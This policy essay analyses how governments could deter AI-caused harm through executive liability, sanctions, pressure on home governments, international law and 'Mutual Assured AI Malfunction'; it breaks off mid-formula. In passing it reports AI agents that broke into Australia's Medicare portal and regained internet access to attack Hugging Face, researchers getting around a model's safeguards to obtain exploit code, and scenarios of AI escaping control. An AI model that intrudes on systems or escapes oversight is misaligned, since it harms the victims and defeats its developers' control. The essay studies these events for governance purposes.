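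**Indictments.** *Who Goes to Jail When AI Kills?* (Sentinel Intelligence, 2026) argues that almost nobody would be criminally liable if an escaped AI system blacked out a city, because the American laws against damaging computers and energy facilities require intent. Food and drug law is stricter. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) cites two Supreme Court cases, *Dotterweich* (1943) and *Park* (1975), that upheld the convictions of senior officers without requiring proof that they knew about the violations. An officer could avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. John Park, who ran a supermarket chain with rats in one of its warehouses, was fined $250. But in 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of an Iowa egg company to three months in prison over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not shown that the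 executives knew the eggs were contaminated. A legislature would have to write a similar offence for AI.

A Canadian judge let Meng's extradition case continue in 2020 because lying to a bank is also fraud in Canada. If Australia created a new crime of careless AI development, it couldn't easily extradite an American for it unless the United States had a similar crime. Some countries don't extradite their own citizens at all, which is why none of the men convicted over the downing of MH17 is in a Dutch prison.

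**Denial of market access.** The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2023 that a company whose system crosses a red line should be removed from the market and fined 10 percent of its annual revenue, according to Fortune (2023). The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to have a general-purpose model withdrawn. Losing a large market would hurt a developer more than most fines, but customers there would lose the product, and the developer's agents could still reach servers in that market.

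### How often targeted sanctions work

The best evidence on sanctions against particular people and companies comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than forty scholars and officials. It divided 23 country cases of United Nations sanctions into 63 episodes and asked whether the sanctions in each had coerced the target into changing its behavior, constrained it by denying it things like money or weapons, or signaled that the target had violated an international norm.

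*How and When Do Sanctions Work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, reports that sanctions succeeded in coercing their targets 10 percent of the time, but succeeded in constraining or signaling 27 percent of the time. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) gives preliminary rates of 13 percent for coercion, 42 percent for constraint and 43 percent for signaling, based on 56 episodes. With so few episodes, these rates depend heavily on how researchers classify each episode.

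Even 10 percent may overstate the effect of sanctions. Eckert (2016) told a US Senate committee in *Statement for the Record* that governments never used them alone. Negotiations accompanied more than 95 percent of the episodes, and some use of force accompanied 52 percent. On the other hand, the count leaves out targets that gave in to a threat before anyone imposed sanctions. Biersteker and van Bergeijk think threats work better than the sanctions themselves, so the sample is skewed in the same way as the one Fearon found in studies of deterrence.

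AI executives may be easier to coerce than the militias and governments in these studies. They need foreign customers and investors, and a deterring government could make a narrow demand, such as handing over the logs of a particular run. Biersteker and van Bergeijk found that narrow demands and close trade ties both make sanctions more likely to succeed. In a separate database of country-wide sanctions, the success rate rose from about a third to almost half when trade between the two countries exceeded 10 percent of the target's economy.

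Sanctions have had better results when used to constrain their targets, but this is less relevant to executives, because freezing an executive's bank account doesn't stop a model, while cutting a developer off from chips might.

Later critics doubt that targeted sanctions have clear aims. Chatham House (2025) describes competing goals, exaggerated promises and weak enforcement. It has also warned of "sanctions stasis," in which people stay on a list indefinitely because nobody has said what would get them off it (Chatham House). That breaks the assurance, as the blacklist did for Huawei. United Nations University argues that targeted sanctions often fail to deter targets or change their behavior. They may also harm bystanders. In African cases from 1992 to 2008, targeted sanctions harmed human rights to a degree statistically indistinguishable from conventional sanctions, according to Poliscidata's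 *How Targeted Sanctions Can Make Human Rights Worse*.

REDRESS's *Evaluating Targeted Sanctions* (2023) defends sanctions on different grounds, arguing that official condemnation has value for victims even if the target doesn't change. I find this convincing for torturers and corrupt officials, but the argument is much weaker for an executive whose company took reasonable care, because there is no wrongdoing to condemn.

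### The case for personal liability

Toby Walsh doubts that any fine can hurt a trillion-dollar company. He told Information Age that OpenAI's officers "need to be held accountable" because the company could easily have stopped the hacks. The Common Dreams opinion article *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk, We Should Nail Them* (2026) compares AI executives to drunk drivers. The comparison is useful because police can arrest a drunk driver before he hits anyone, even if he never meant to.

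A much smaller fine can also deter an executive if it falls on them personally rather than on the company. Suppose an executive owns 0.1 percent of a developer and will get a $1 million bonus for releasing a model on time. Meeting the deadline requires skipping some of the monitoring, and an inspector has an even chance of noticing. A fine on the company would have to exceed $2 billion before the executive's share of the expected loss outweighed the bonus, while a personal fine would only have to exceed $2 million. The company's owners could take the bonus back after a violation, but they may also want the model released on time.

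The company might pay the executive's fine or buy insurance against it, but he would have to serve a prison sentence himself, which is one reason to consider criminal liability.

### The case against it

Proving fault is difficult, and more so against an individual than against a company. Michael Duffy of Monash University expects it to be hard to show that harm was foreseeable, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney thinks civil penalties will be much more useful. He would model the rules on workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges.

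Executives could also protect themselves by making sure warnings never reach them. British banking regulators reduce this problem by requiring banks to name in advance the manager responsible for each important function. In 2023 they fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 after a failed computer upgrade locked customers out of their accounts. They did not have to prove that he intended the failure, only that he had not taken reasonable steps to oversee a supplier before the upgrade.

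Foreign executives can avoid arrest by staying in friendly countries. Canada could arrest Meng only because she was changing planes there, and an executive who knows about an indictment can choose another route. Staying away from major markets is a penalty, but a much lighter one than prison.

The home government may retaliate too. In December 2025 the United States barred entry to Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had helped create the EU's rules for online platforms. It accused him and four campaigners of trying to censor Americans. The United States would probably respond more strongly if a foreign government jailed the head of an American AI company.

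Personal liability also gives executives a stronger motive to hide incidents, and may make it harder to investigate those that are discovered. In the United States, people can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, but companies have no such right. An engineer who would have explained a mistake to a safety investigator may say nothing if a prosecutor could use the answer.

### Has any government charged an AI executive?

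No government seems to have charged or sanctioned an AI executive over something a model did that nobody intended. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) calls for legal consequences for executives who knowingly endanger the public, but "knowingly" would exclude many unchosen crossings. In February 2026 French prosecutors summoned Elon Musk for questioning in an investigation that partly concerned sexual deepfakes made by his company's chatbot, Grok. But users had asked for those images, so the case differs from one in which an agent breaks into a server by itself.

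Self-driving cars provide closer precedents. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been watching a video on her phone, but she hadn't designed the car or decided that one person was enough to supervise it.

In 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators. It later admitted filing a false report and paid $500,000 in an agreement with prosecutors, who didn't charge any executives. But in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of hiding a data theft from regulators, and he received three years' probation.

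Meng, Cruise and Sullivan all got into trouble for deceiving someone. Because lying about an accident is deliberate even when the accident isn't, governments could threaten AI executives with prison much more credibly for concealing a crossing than for the crossing itself, provided the law required them to report crossings. But an executive who ran a careless company would have nothing to fear from that threat if they reported every incident honestly.

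## Ransomware in Russia and the US order to Anthropic: can a government pass the pressure on?

A government that punishes foreign executives usually ends up in a dispute with their home government, which could have restrained the company much more easily. It can instead threaten the home government and rely on it to pass the pressure on. This can work only if the home government is willing and able to restrain its own companies. Russia's treatment of ransomware gangs tested willingness, and a June 2026 US order to Anthropic tested ability.

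### Fourteen arrests in Russia

Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to lock a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 one gang's attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American East Coast for several days. In early July another gang, REvil, disrupted about 1,500 businesses through an attack on the software company Kaseya. Both gangs appeared to work from Russia.

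President Biden phoned President Putin on July 9. DW's *US-Russia ties* (2021) quotes Biden as saying he expected Russia to act against ransomware from its soil "even though it's not sponsored by the state," if the United States supplied enough information about who was responsible. An official in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on President Biden's Call* (2021) said Washington had already made several specific requests, though the Kremlin denied receiving a formal one. Biden also reserved the right to act himself, and when a reporter asked whether it made sense to attack the gangs' servers, he said yes.

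On January 14, 2022, Russia's security service, the FSB, detained 14 REvil suspects in raids across the country and seized cash and 20 expensive cars. In the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022), an official credited diplomacy for the arrests and said that one of the detainees had carried out the Colonial Pipeline attack. According to Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022), some observers thought Russia could have made the arrests months earlier and was now using them to distract from Ukraine. REvil was also an easy gang to give up because it had already shut down in 2021, when Reuters reported that American agencies and their foreign partners had hacked its servers.

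Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks after the raids, and the two governments' working group on ransomware stopped meeting. Russia blames the United States for leaving the group in March 2022, according to TASS's *US not cooperating with Russia's Security Council on cybersecurity since 2022*. But Interfax reported in *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025) that a senior Russian security official had told the newspaper Kommersant that cooperation could restart if Washington wanted it.

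The prosecutions then shrank. According to CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a 'dead end,' Russian media reports* (2022), prosecutors had only enough evidence to accuse the suspects of using card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States. One defense lawyer suggested letting the men work for Russia's security services against Ukrainian hackers. Prosecutors brought eight of the 14 to court. Four received sentences of four and a half to six years in October 2024, according to The Record's *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released because of the time they had already spent in custody. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) notes that their case concerned payment card fraud, not the gang's ransomware attacks.

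### Did the attacks stop?

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, counts ransomware incidents from banks' reports of suspicious activity. Its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) gives 1,403 incidents for 2021, 1,206 for 2022, 1,512 for 2023 and 1,476 for 2024. The count fell by 14 percent in 2022, the year of the arrests, and was above its 2021 level in the next two years.

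That dip is weak evidence that Biden's pressure worked. Cooperation lasted only a few weeks into 2022, and the war disrupted gangs that had both Russian and Ukrainian members. Ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024, from $1.1 billion to $734 million, and that drop is easier to explain. It followed American and British operations that disrupted two of the largest gangs, ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit, without needing Russia to arrest anyone.

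The raids in January 2022 showed that Russia could find its hackers when it wanted to, but it usually had little reason to. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024) describes security officers taking bribes from cybercriminals as a kind of tax for looking away. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies imposed heavy sanctions that Russia could not have lifted by arresting more hackers. Russia therefore no longer had any assurance that complying would spare it punishment, just as the hackers became more useful to the state.

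A government might cooperate over AI agents on similar terms, as long as relations are good and the agents find nothing it wants. Evidence should be less of an obstacle than in the ransomware case. Russian officials complained that the US government had not shared enough information for a full prosecution, but the most important evidence about an AI agent is in the developer's records, which the home government can demand under its own law.

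### Eighteen days of export controls

In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the American arrangement for reviewing new AI models a de facto licensing system. The administration hasn't published its framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The arrangement grew out of an executive order of June 2, 2026, which asked for voluntary cooperation and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to end public access to two models.

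Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter," which tells a specific company that it needs a license to export something. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

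The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown doubts that these powers cover the order. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the government had already used this power to control chip exports to China, but calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

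The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that much weaker models could do the same. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

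On June 26 the department let a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models.

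Other developers noticed the order to Anthropic. OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners, on June 26. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, calls the treatment of Anthropic an implicit threat to every future model. The threat probably worked on OpenAI because a release is easy to deter, since someone at the company chooses the date and can postpone it.

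### Release and internal testing

On June 18, while the controls were in force, an internal OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The same day, the agents that later attacked Hugging Face got back onto the internet. Most of them ran on the research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a pre-release review would not have examined it.

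Export law is a poor tool for this problem because it governs who receives a technology. For two weeks, the letter to Anthropic applied even to the company's own foreign employees, but American employees could still run the same models with whatever access and monitoring the company chose.

Suppose AI agents cause 100 crossings a year, 90 of them during internal training and testing. A release rule that prevented half of the other ten would stop five, while inspections that prevented a fifth of the internal ones would stop 18. A foreign government that wants fewer crossings should therefore ask for supervision of internal runs, even if a ban on a famous model would look tougher.

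Congress could provide the missing authority. The Center for American Progress mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Until something like them passes, the federal framework is voluntary, and another Just Security article argues that a voluntary system can't bind "the developer who would rather not be bound."

### What China can require

Chinese law gives the authorities more formal control over release. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm if it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Officials can demand explanations of the company's training data and methods. The rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they apparently would not cover an internal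 test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. The American framework does not cover such a test either.

Beijing's informal power may matter more than these rules. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later they fined it about 8 billion yuan. A government that can do this to one of the country's largest technology companies could probably stop a developer's test runs quickly, even if the 2023 rules exempt them.

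Neither government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the American framework leaves such open models alone, and some of the most advanced ones, including Kimi K3 and Qwen, are Chinese. Pressuring Beijing therefore won't remove a copy that someone in a third country is running carelessly.

### Strong hosts and weak hosts

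Governments have long tried to stop armed groups by threatening the states that shelter them. In *Triadic Coercion* (2018), the political scientists Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili studied 70 years of Israeli attempts to do this. They began the project after Israel's 2006 war with Hizballah, in which Israel bombed Lebanon heavily and demanded that its government take responsibility for the group. They wondered why anyone expected this to work on a state known to be weaker than the group.

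The book concludes that a strong government is easier to coerce than a weak one. According to George Washington University's summary, a host government needs internal cohesion and working institutions to move against an armed group, and a weak one lacks both however much it fears punishment. Syria, for example, had repeated coups in the 1950s and 1960s, and Israeli reprisals failed to end Palestinian raids from its territory. After Hafez al-Assad consolidated his rule in the 1970s, the border stayed quiet for decades, although Syria went on supporting armed groups in Lebanon.

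Pearlman and Atzili point to strategic culture to explain why a government would keep threatening hosts that can't comply. Strategic culture is the set of beliefs and habits that make a military response feel necessary even when it tends to backfire. If an AI agent had just cut power to a government's hospitals, that government might feel the same need to strike someone.

South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* applies the theory to India's dealings with Bhutan and Pakistan, and likewise finds that the host's strength matters. But strength isn't enough if the host is unwilling to act. Pakistan's powerful army has supported some of the militants India wanted it to suppress. Russia was strong enough to round up REvil in a day but later lost interest.

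A later article, *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023), places more emphasis on the leverage that the state in the middle has over the final target. In 1938 Nazi Germany got Britain and France to press Czechoslovakia into giving up territory. Britain and France didn't govern Czechoslovakia, but it depended on them for protection. Similarly, a country that supplies a developer with chips or data centers might restrain it without being its home government.

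### Is a home government that needs its AI companies strong or weak?

The United States looks like a strong host when it knows which model it wants to stop. One government letter took two of the world's most advanced models offline the day it arrived, and AI companies have no militias with which to resist such an order.

The companies do have most of the knowledge. The government acted against Fable 5 because of a discovery by Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. To end the dispute, Anthropic offered its own technical staff to work beside government evaluators, and some of its computing power for their tests. These offers are useful, but they leave the regulator relying on the company it regulates. Csernatoni (2026), in *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI*, makes a similar complaint about the Hugging Face attack, which outsiders could investigate only as far as the developers chose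 to share their data. A government in this position can stop a run that somebody reports, but it won't hear about most runs.

Economic growth also affects how willing a government is to restrict its AI companies. Spending on AI data centers accounted for a large part of American economic growth in 2025, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. The government may have ended the controls quickly because it got the filter and the promises it wanted, or because it was unwilling to keep a leading product off the market for longer. The public record doesn't show which. Either way, a foreign threat would have to outweigh the economic harm of much longer restrictions.

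The June order's effect also depends on why developers think the government issued it. The Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security noted speculation that the government was singling the company out. If developers come to believe that restrictions depend on political favor, they will put more effort into lobbying than into monitoring, and pressure from their home government won't make them more careful.

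A foreign threat is most likely to work if it demands something the home government can already do, such as taking a specific model offline or handing over its logs. Demanding that no American AI agent ever cross a red line again would hold the US government responsible for something it can't guarantee, as Israel did with the Lebanese government. It would also help the companies, because they could call any new regulation a surrender to foreigners.

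### From Corfu to the climate opinion

Biden's demand in 2021 resembled a legal duty called due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to stop private people from using its territory to harm other states. The leading case began in October 1946, when two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about them, and it had not warned the ships.

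The judges accepted that a foreign victim can seldom get direct proof of what a government knew, so they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence. That would also help victims of AI agents, since they have no access to the home government's emails. But Albania kept watch on its coast, and the United States keeps no comparable watch on developers' test runs. In the Medicare case, nothing suggests that American officials knew about the agent before OpenAI did. If a government has no duty to act until it knows of a danger, it can even benefit from not looking.

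The court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change offers a way around this. The court said that states must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state can break this duty by failing to regulate the emissions of private companies. The duty applies to foreseeable risks, so a government doesn't have to know about a particular power station. The court added that what counts as diligence depends partly on a state's means.

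Advisory opinions aren't binding, and this one concerned the environment. Governments also disagree about whether international law imposes a duty of due diligence over computer networks. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept that it does, while Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted it. If courts do extend the climate reasoning to AI, the events of 2026 will count against the United States. It can't call the risk unforeseeable after so many disclosed break-ins, and the letter to Anthropic makes it hard to argue that it lacks the means to act.

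### What a victim may do about it

A state that suffers such a breach may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending part of a trade agreement. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The victim must first ask the other state to comply. Its measures must be proportionate and must not involve force, and it must end them once the other state complies.

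These conditions provide the assurance that threats often lack. They also rule out pure deterrence by punishment, since a state may use countermeasures only to make the other state meet its obligations, including any compensation it owes, and not to make an example of it. Milder responses, such as refusing visas or canceling official visits, are generally legal even when the other state has not breached any obligation.

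| What the home government did | Has it broken a duty? | What the victim may do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the crossing | Yes, if the crossing violated the victim's rights | Countermeasures |
| Knew about the agent and let it continue | Yes, where due diligence applies | Countermeasures until it acts and compensates |
| Knew the general risk but required no precautions | Disputed, though the climate opinion supports the victim | Legal but unfriendly steps, and countermeasures at its own risk |
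| Supervised its developers properly | No | Legal but unfriendly steps, and emergency action against a grave and imminent danger |

A state takes countermeasures "at its own risk" because it breaks the law itself if it misjudges the facts and targets an innocent government. The emergency action in the last row falls under a separate rule called necessity. This rule might let a victim disable a foreign server from which an agent was attacking its power grid, if nothing else would work, even though the server's government had done nothing wrong.

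In the Corfu case, the court found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty when its navy swept the channel without permission three weeks after the explosions, partly to collect the mines as evidence. A government that broke into a developer's servers to copy an agent's logs would risk the same ruling.

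## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and whether the danger to oneself already deters

A government that breaks into a foreign developer's servers after a crossing is on weak legal ground. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to do much more than that, and to do it before any crossing. They argue that if a government sees a rival about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, it will try to wreck the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

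The rival has two reasons to interfere. If the project succeeds, its owner might be able to dominate everyone else, and if the owner loses control of the AI, the damage will spread to other countries. The threatened attacks escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities, which gives the owner several chances to back down.

### A line that somebody chooses to cross

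MAIM puts the red line at a huge training project, which somebody has to decide to start, pay for and keep running. Somebody therefore chooses to cross the line and can reverse that choice by canceling the project. Both assumptions fail for an unchosen crossing, such as when an OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare portal without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The threatening government also doesn't have to find out what officials intended or how careful the developer was, because it would attack a project that was about to succeed as readily as one that was about to run out of control.

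Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction suggest drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call this the most plausible route to dominance. They also consider it a plausible way to lose control, because people would supervise very little while the systems changed very fast. They think even a country's allies would have reason to object.

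This line is far above anything that happened in Australia. The agents didn't need an intelligence recursion to get into the Medicare portal or Hugging Face, and no government would bomb a data center to protect health statistics. At best, MAIM could prevent later and much worse crossings. A line low enough to prevent ordinary crossings would cover most of the AI industry, and few people would believe a threat to attack all of it.

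### Does sabotage punish or deny?

MIRI classes an attack on the project itself as denial, because it makes the project likely to fail, and an attack on anything else as punishment. The distinction matters if sabotage works only part of the time. Suppose a project costs 20, would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and has an even chance of success without interference. The government running it expects to gain 30. If the threat of sabotage reduces the chance of success below 20 percent, the project is no longer worth starting. If the chance falls only to 30 percent, the government still expects to gain 10. To deter the project, a rival would also have to threaten a punishment that outweighs that gain, such as attacks on ports or power stations.

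MIRI doubts that sabotage alone is enough. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could restore an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In war games about superintelligence, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

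Cutting off the electricity might not be enough either. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney) includes energy infrastructure among the possible targets. But *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection. It concludes that even American authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its owner's control in the United States. One difficulty is finding the machines the AI runs on, and a foreign saboteur would have the same problem.

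Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its program whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers sabotage. In the example, defiance risks only the 20 spent on the project, so the government has little reason to comply unless sabotage is nearly certain to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the project continues, because the government would have to spend money on protecting its data centers instead of on research, and might choose a slower method that alarmed its rivals less. This is plausible, but slowing a project achieves less than deterring it.

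### Could a rival see the line being reached?

A nuclear attack is hard to miss, whereas AI develops in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this one of the main differences between nuclear deterrence and MAIM. MIRI adds that a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so there may be no separate project to watch. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI coding agents already do so much of the engineering that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may have begun. If so, governments have let the first steps pass without attacking anyone.

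A foreign government also has to judge all this from outside. Even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. Wildeford and Delaney think countries might hide data centers or spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced projects still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too big and too hot to put underground easily, and that most laboratories' security is lax enough for a well-funded spy agency to penetrate. They are probably right that rivals can find the buildings, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the computers in a building are running models for customers or using them to design their successors.

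The two sides also disagree about how much time a rival would have to notice a recursion and respond. MIRI considers it plausible that the recursion would go too fast for that. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade governments to accept them. MIRI calls this circular, since a threat to punish crossing a red line works only if the government making it can already detect a crossing, which is what the inspections are for. A government could avoid this problem by making threats unrelated to dangerous AI until it got inspections, but other governments would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

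Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. No country has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, they say, although the United States has never specified how much damage would bring a nuclear response. They add that laws contain vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior. But a court decides what was reasonable after hearing evidence from both sides, whereas under MAIM the rival decides alone, perhaps based on a spy's report. A government that can't tell which projects are safe may suffer sabotage even though it meant to comply. Vagueness therefore raises *q* in the condition (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*, which weakens the reason to comply.

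MIRI would move the line earlier still, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Rivals can see factories and data centers more easily than they can judge a model, and they would have more time to respond. But an earlier line would also delay useful AI that endangers nobody.

### From sabotage to war

Even a government that saw the line being crossed might do nothing. According to Wildeford and Delaney, the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, though they think an attack would become more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

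Better defenses could make the threat more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) worry mainly that AI will fix software flaws so quickly that cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working, which would leave only missiles. A government might then wrongly conclude that a particular data center was training the most advanced model yet, fire at it and set off a nuclear war. They add that deterrence would also require every important decision-maker to know about MAIM and believe in it beforehand. They don't reject deterrence on these grounds, because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war and they can't tell which is riskier.

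Hendrycks and Khoja go further and blame the danger on the race itself. They argue that frightened governments would attack each other's projects anyway, and that an agreed series of steps would make the attacks less chaotic. The steps would have that effect on governments that would have attacked in any case. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want disrupting a rival's project to become more acceptable, which could tempt governments that would otherwise have held back.

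MAIM also conflicts with ordinary security. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that a developer's security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals from stealing its models but weak enough for foreign governments to watch the project and sabotage it. Under this arrangement, they rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium and the risk of war as high.

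Reassuring a rival is another way to remove its motive for sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A promise is easy to make, and a government that meant to break it could wait until it was too strong for anyone to object. Patell and Guest think reassurance could still work if rivals are unsure whether AI will bring such power, because it then only has to make an attack look less necessary. But good intentions reassure a rival only about what the United States would do with an AI it controlled. A rival that fears an accident would want evidence about the developer's safeguards.

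### Would a government restrain itself anyway?

Foreign threats may be unnecessary if losing control of an AI would hurt its maker first, because the maker would already have reason to hold back. Restraint that comes from fear of harming oneself is called self-deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes a version of this argument about superintelligence. The beliefs that superintelligence would bring decisive military power and that governments care most about survival give a reason to race for it. They also imply that a race could lead to a great-power war or an AI that nobody controls, so a government that wants to survive should prefer not to race if its rival doesn't either.

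In the liability example, precautions cost $6 million a year and avert $10 million in expected harm. Without a race, a state that would suffer more than 60 percent of that harm takes the precautions out of self-interest, with no threat needed, because they save it more than $6 million. A state that would suffer 40 percent saves only $4 million, which is $2 million less than the precautions cost. Since the precautions reduce the chance of a crossing by one percentage point, a penalty of more than $200 million for each crossing would make them worthwhile for that state.

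| Share of the harm that falls on the state | Expected harm it avoids each year | Penalty per crossing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $7 million | None |
| 40% | $4 million | More than $200 million |
| 25% | $2.5 million | More than $350 million |
| None | Nothing | More than $600 million |

These penalties assume that victims trace every crossing to the right state.

The United States was close to the bottom row in the Medicare case, where almost all of the harm fell on Australia. The damage from a worldwide disaster would also fall mostly on other countries. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's economic output, so it would bear about a quarter of the damage if each country's share were proportional to its output.

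But the share matters less when the harm is enormous. If the crossing would do $10 billion of damage instead of $1 billion, the same precautions would avert $100 million in expected harm, and even a state that bore only 7 percent of that harm would take them. Self-deterrence should therefore work better against catastrophes than against the small intrusions that have actually happened.

That assumes leaders believe in the catastrophe. If they think the $1 billion crossing would do only half as much damage, the precautions look worth $5 million at most, and even a state that would suffer all the harm wouldn't buy them. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Such disbelief makes them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to guard against losing control. It would also weaken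 MAIM, which relies on both sides taking the danger seriously.

Leaders who do take the danger seriously may still accept it for a large enough prize. During the Manhattan Project, the American physicist Arthur Compton would not accept more than about a three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that leaders in an AI race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control.

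### The suicide region

A model by the finance researcher David Tan leads to a bleaker conclusion. According to Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a shared disaster may not discourage a race however terrible it would be. Two governments compete to deploy a general AI system, and the winner takes a prize *V*. Deployment costs *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*, and if it isn't, both governments lose *D*. The government that deploys first can expect

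*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the government that waits can expect

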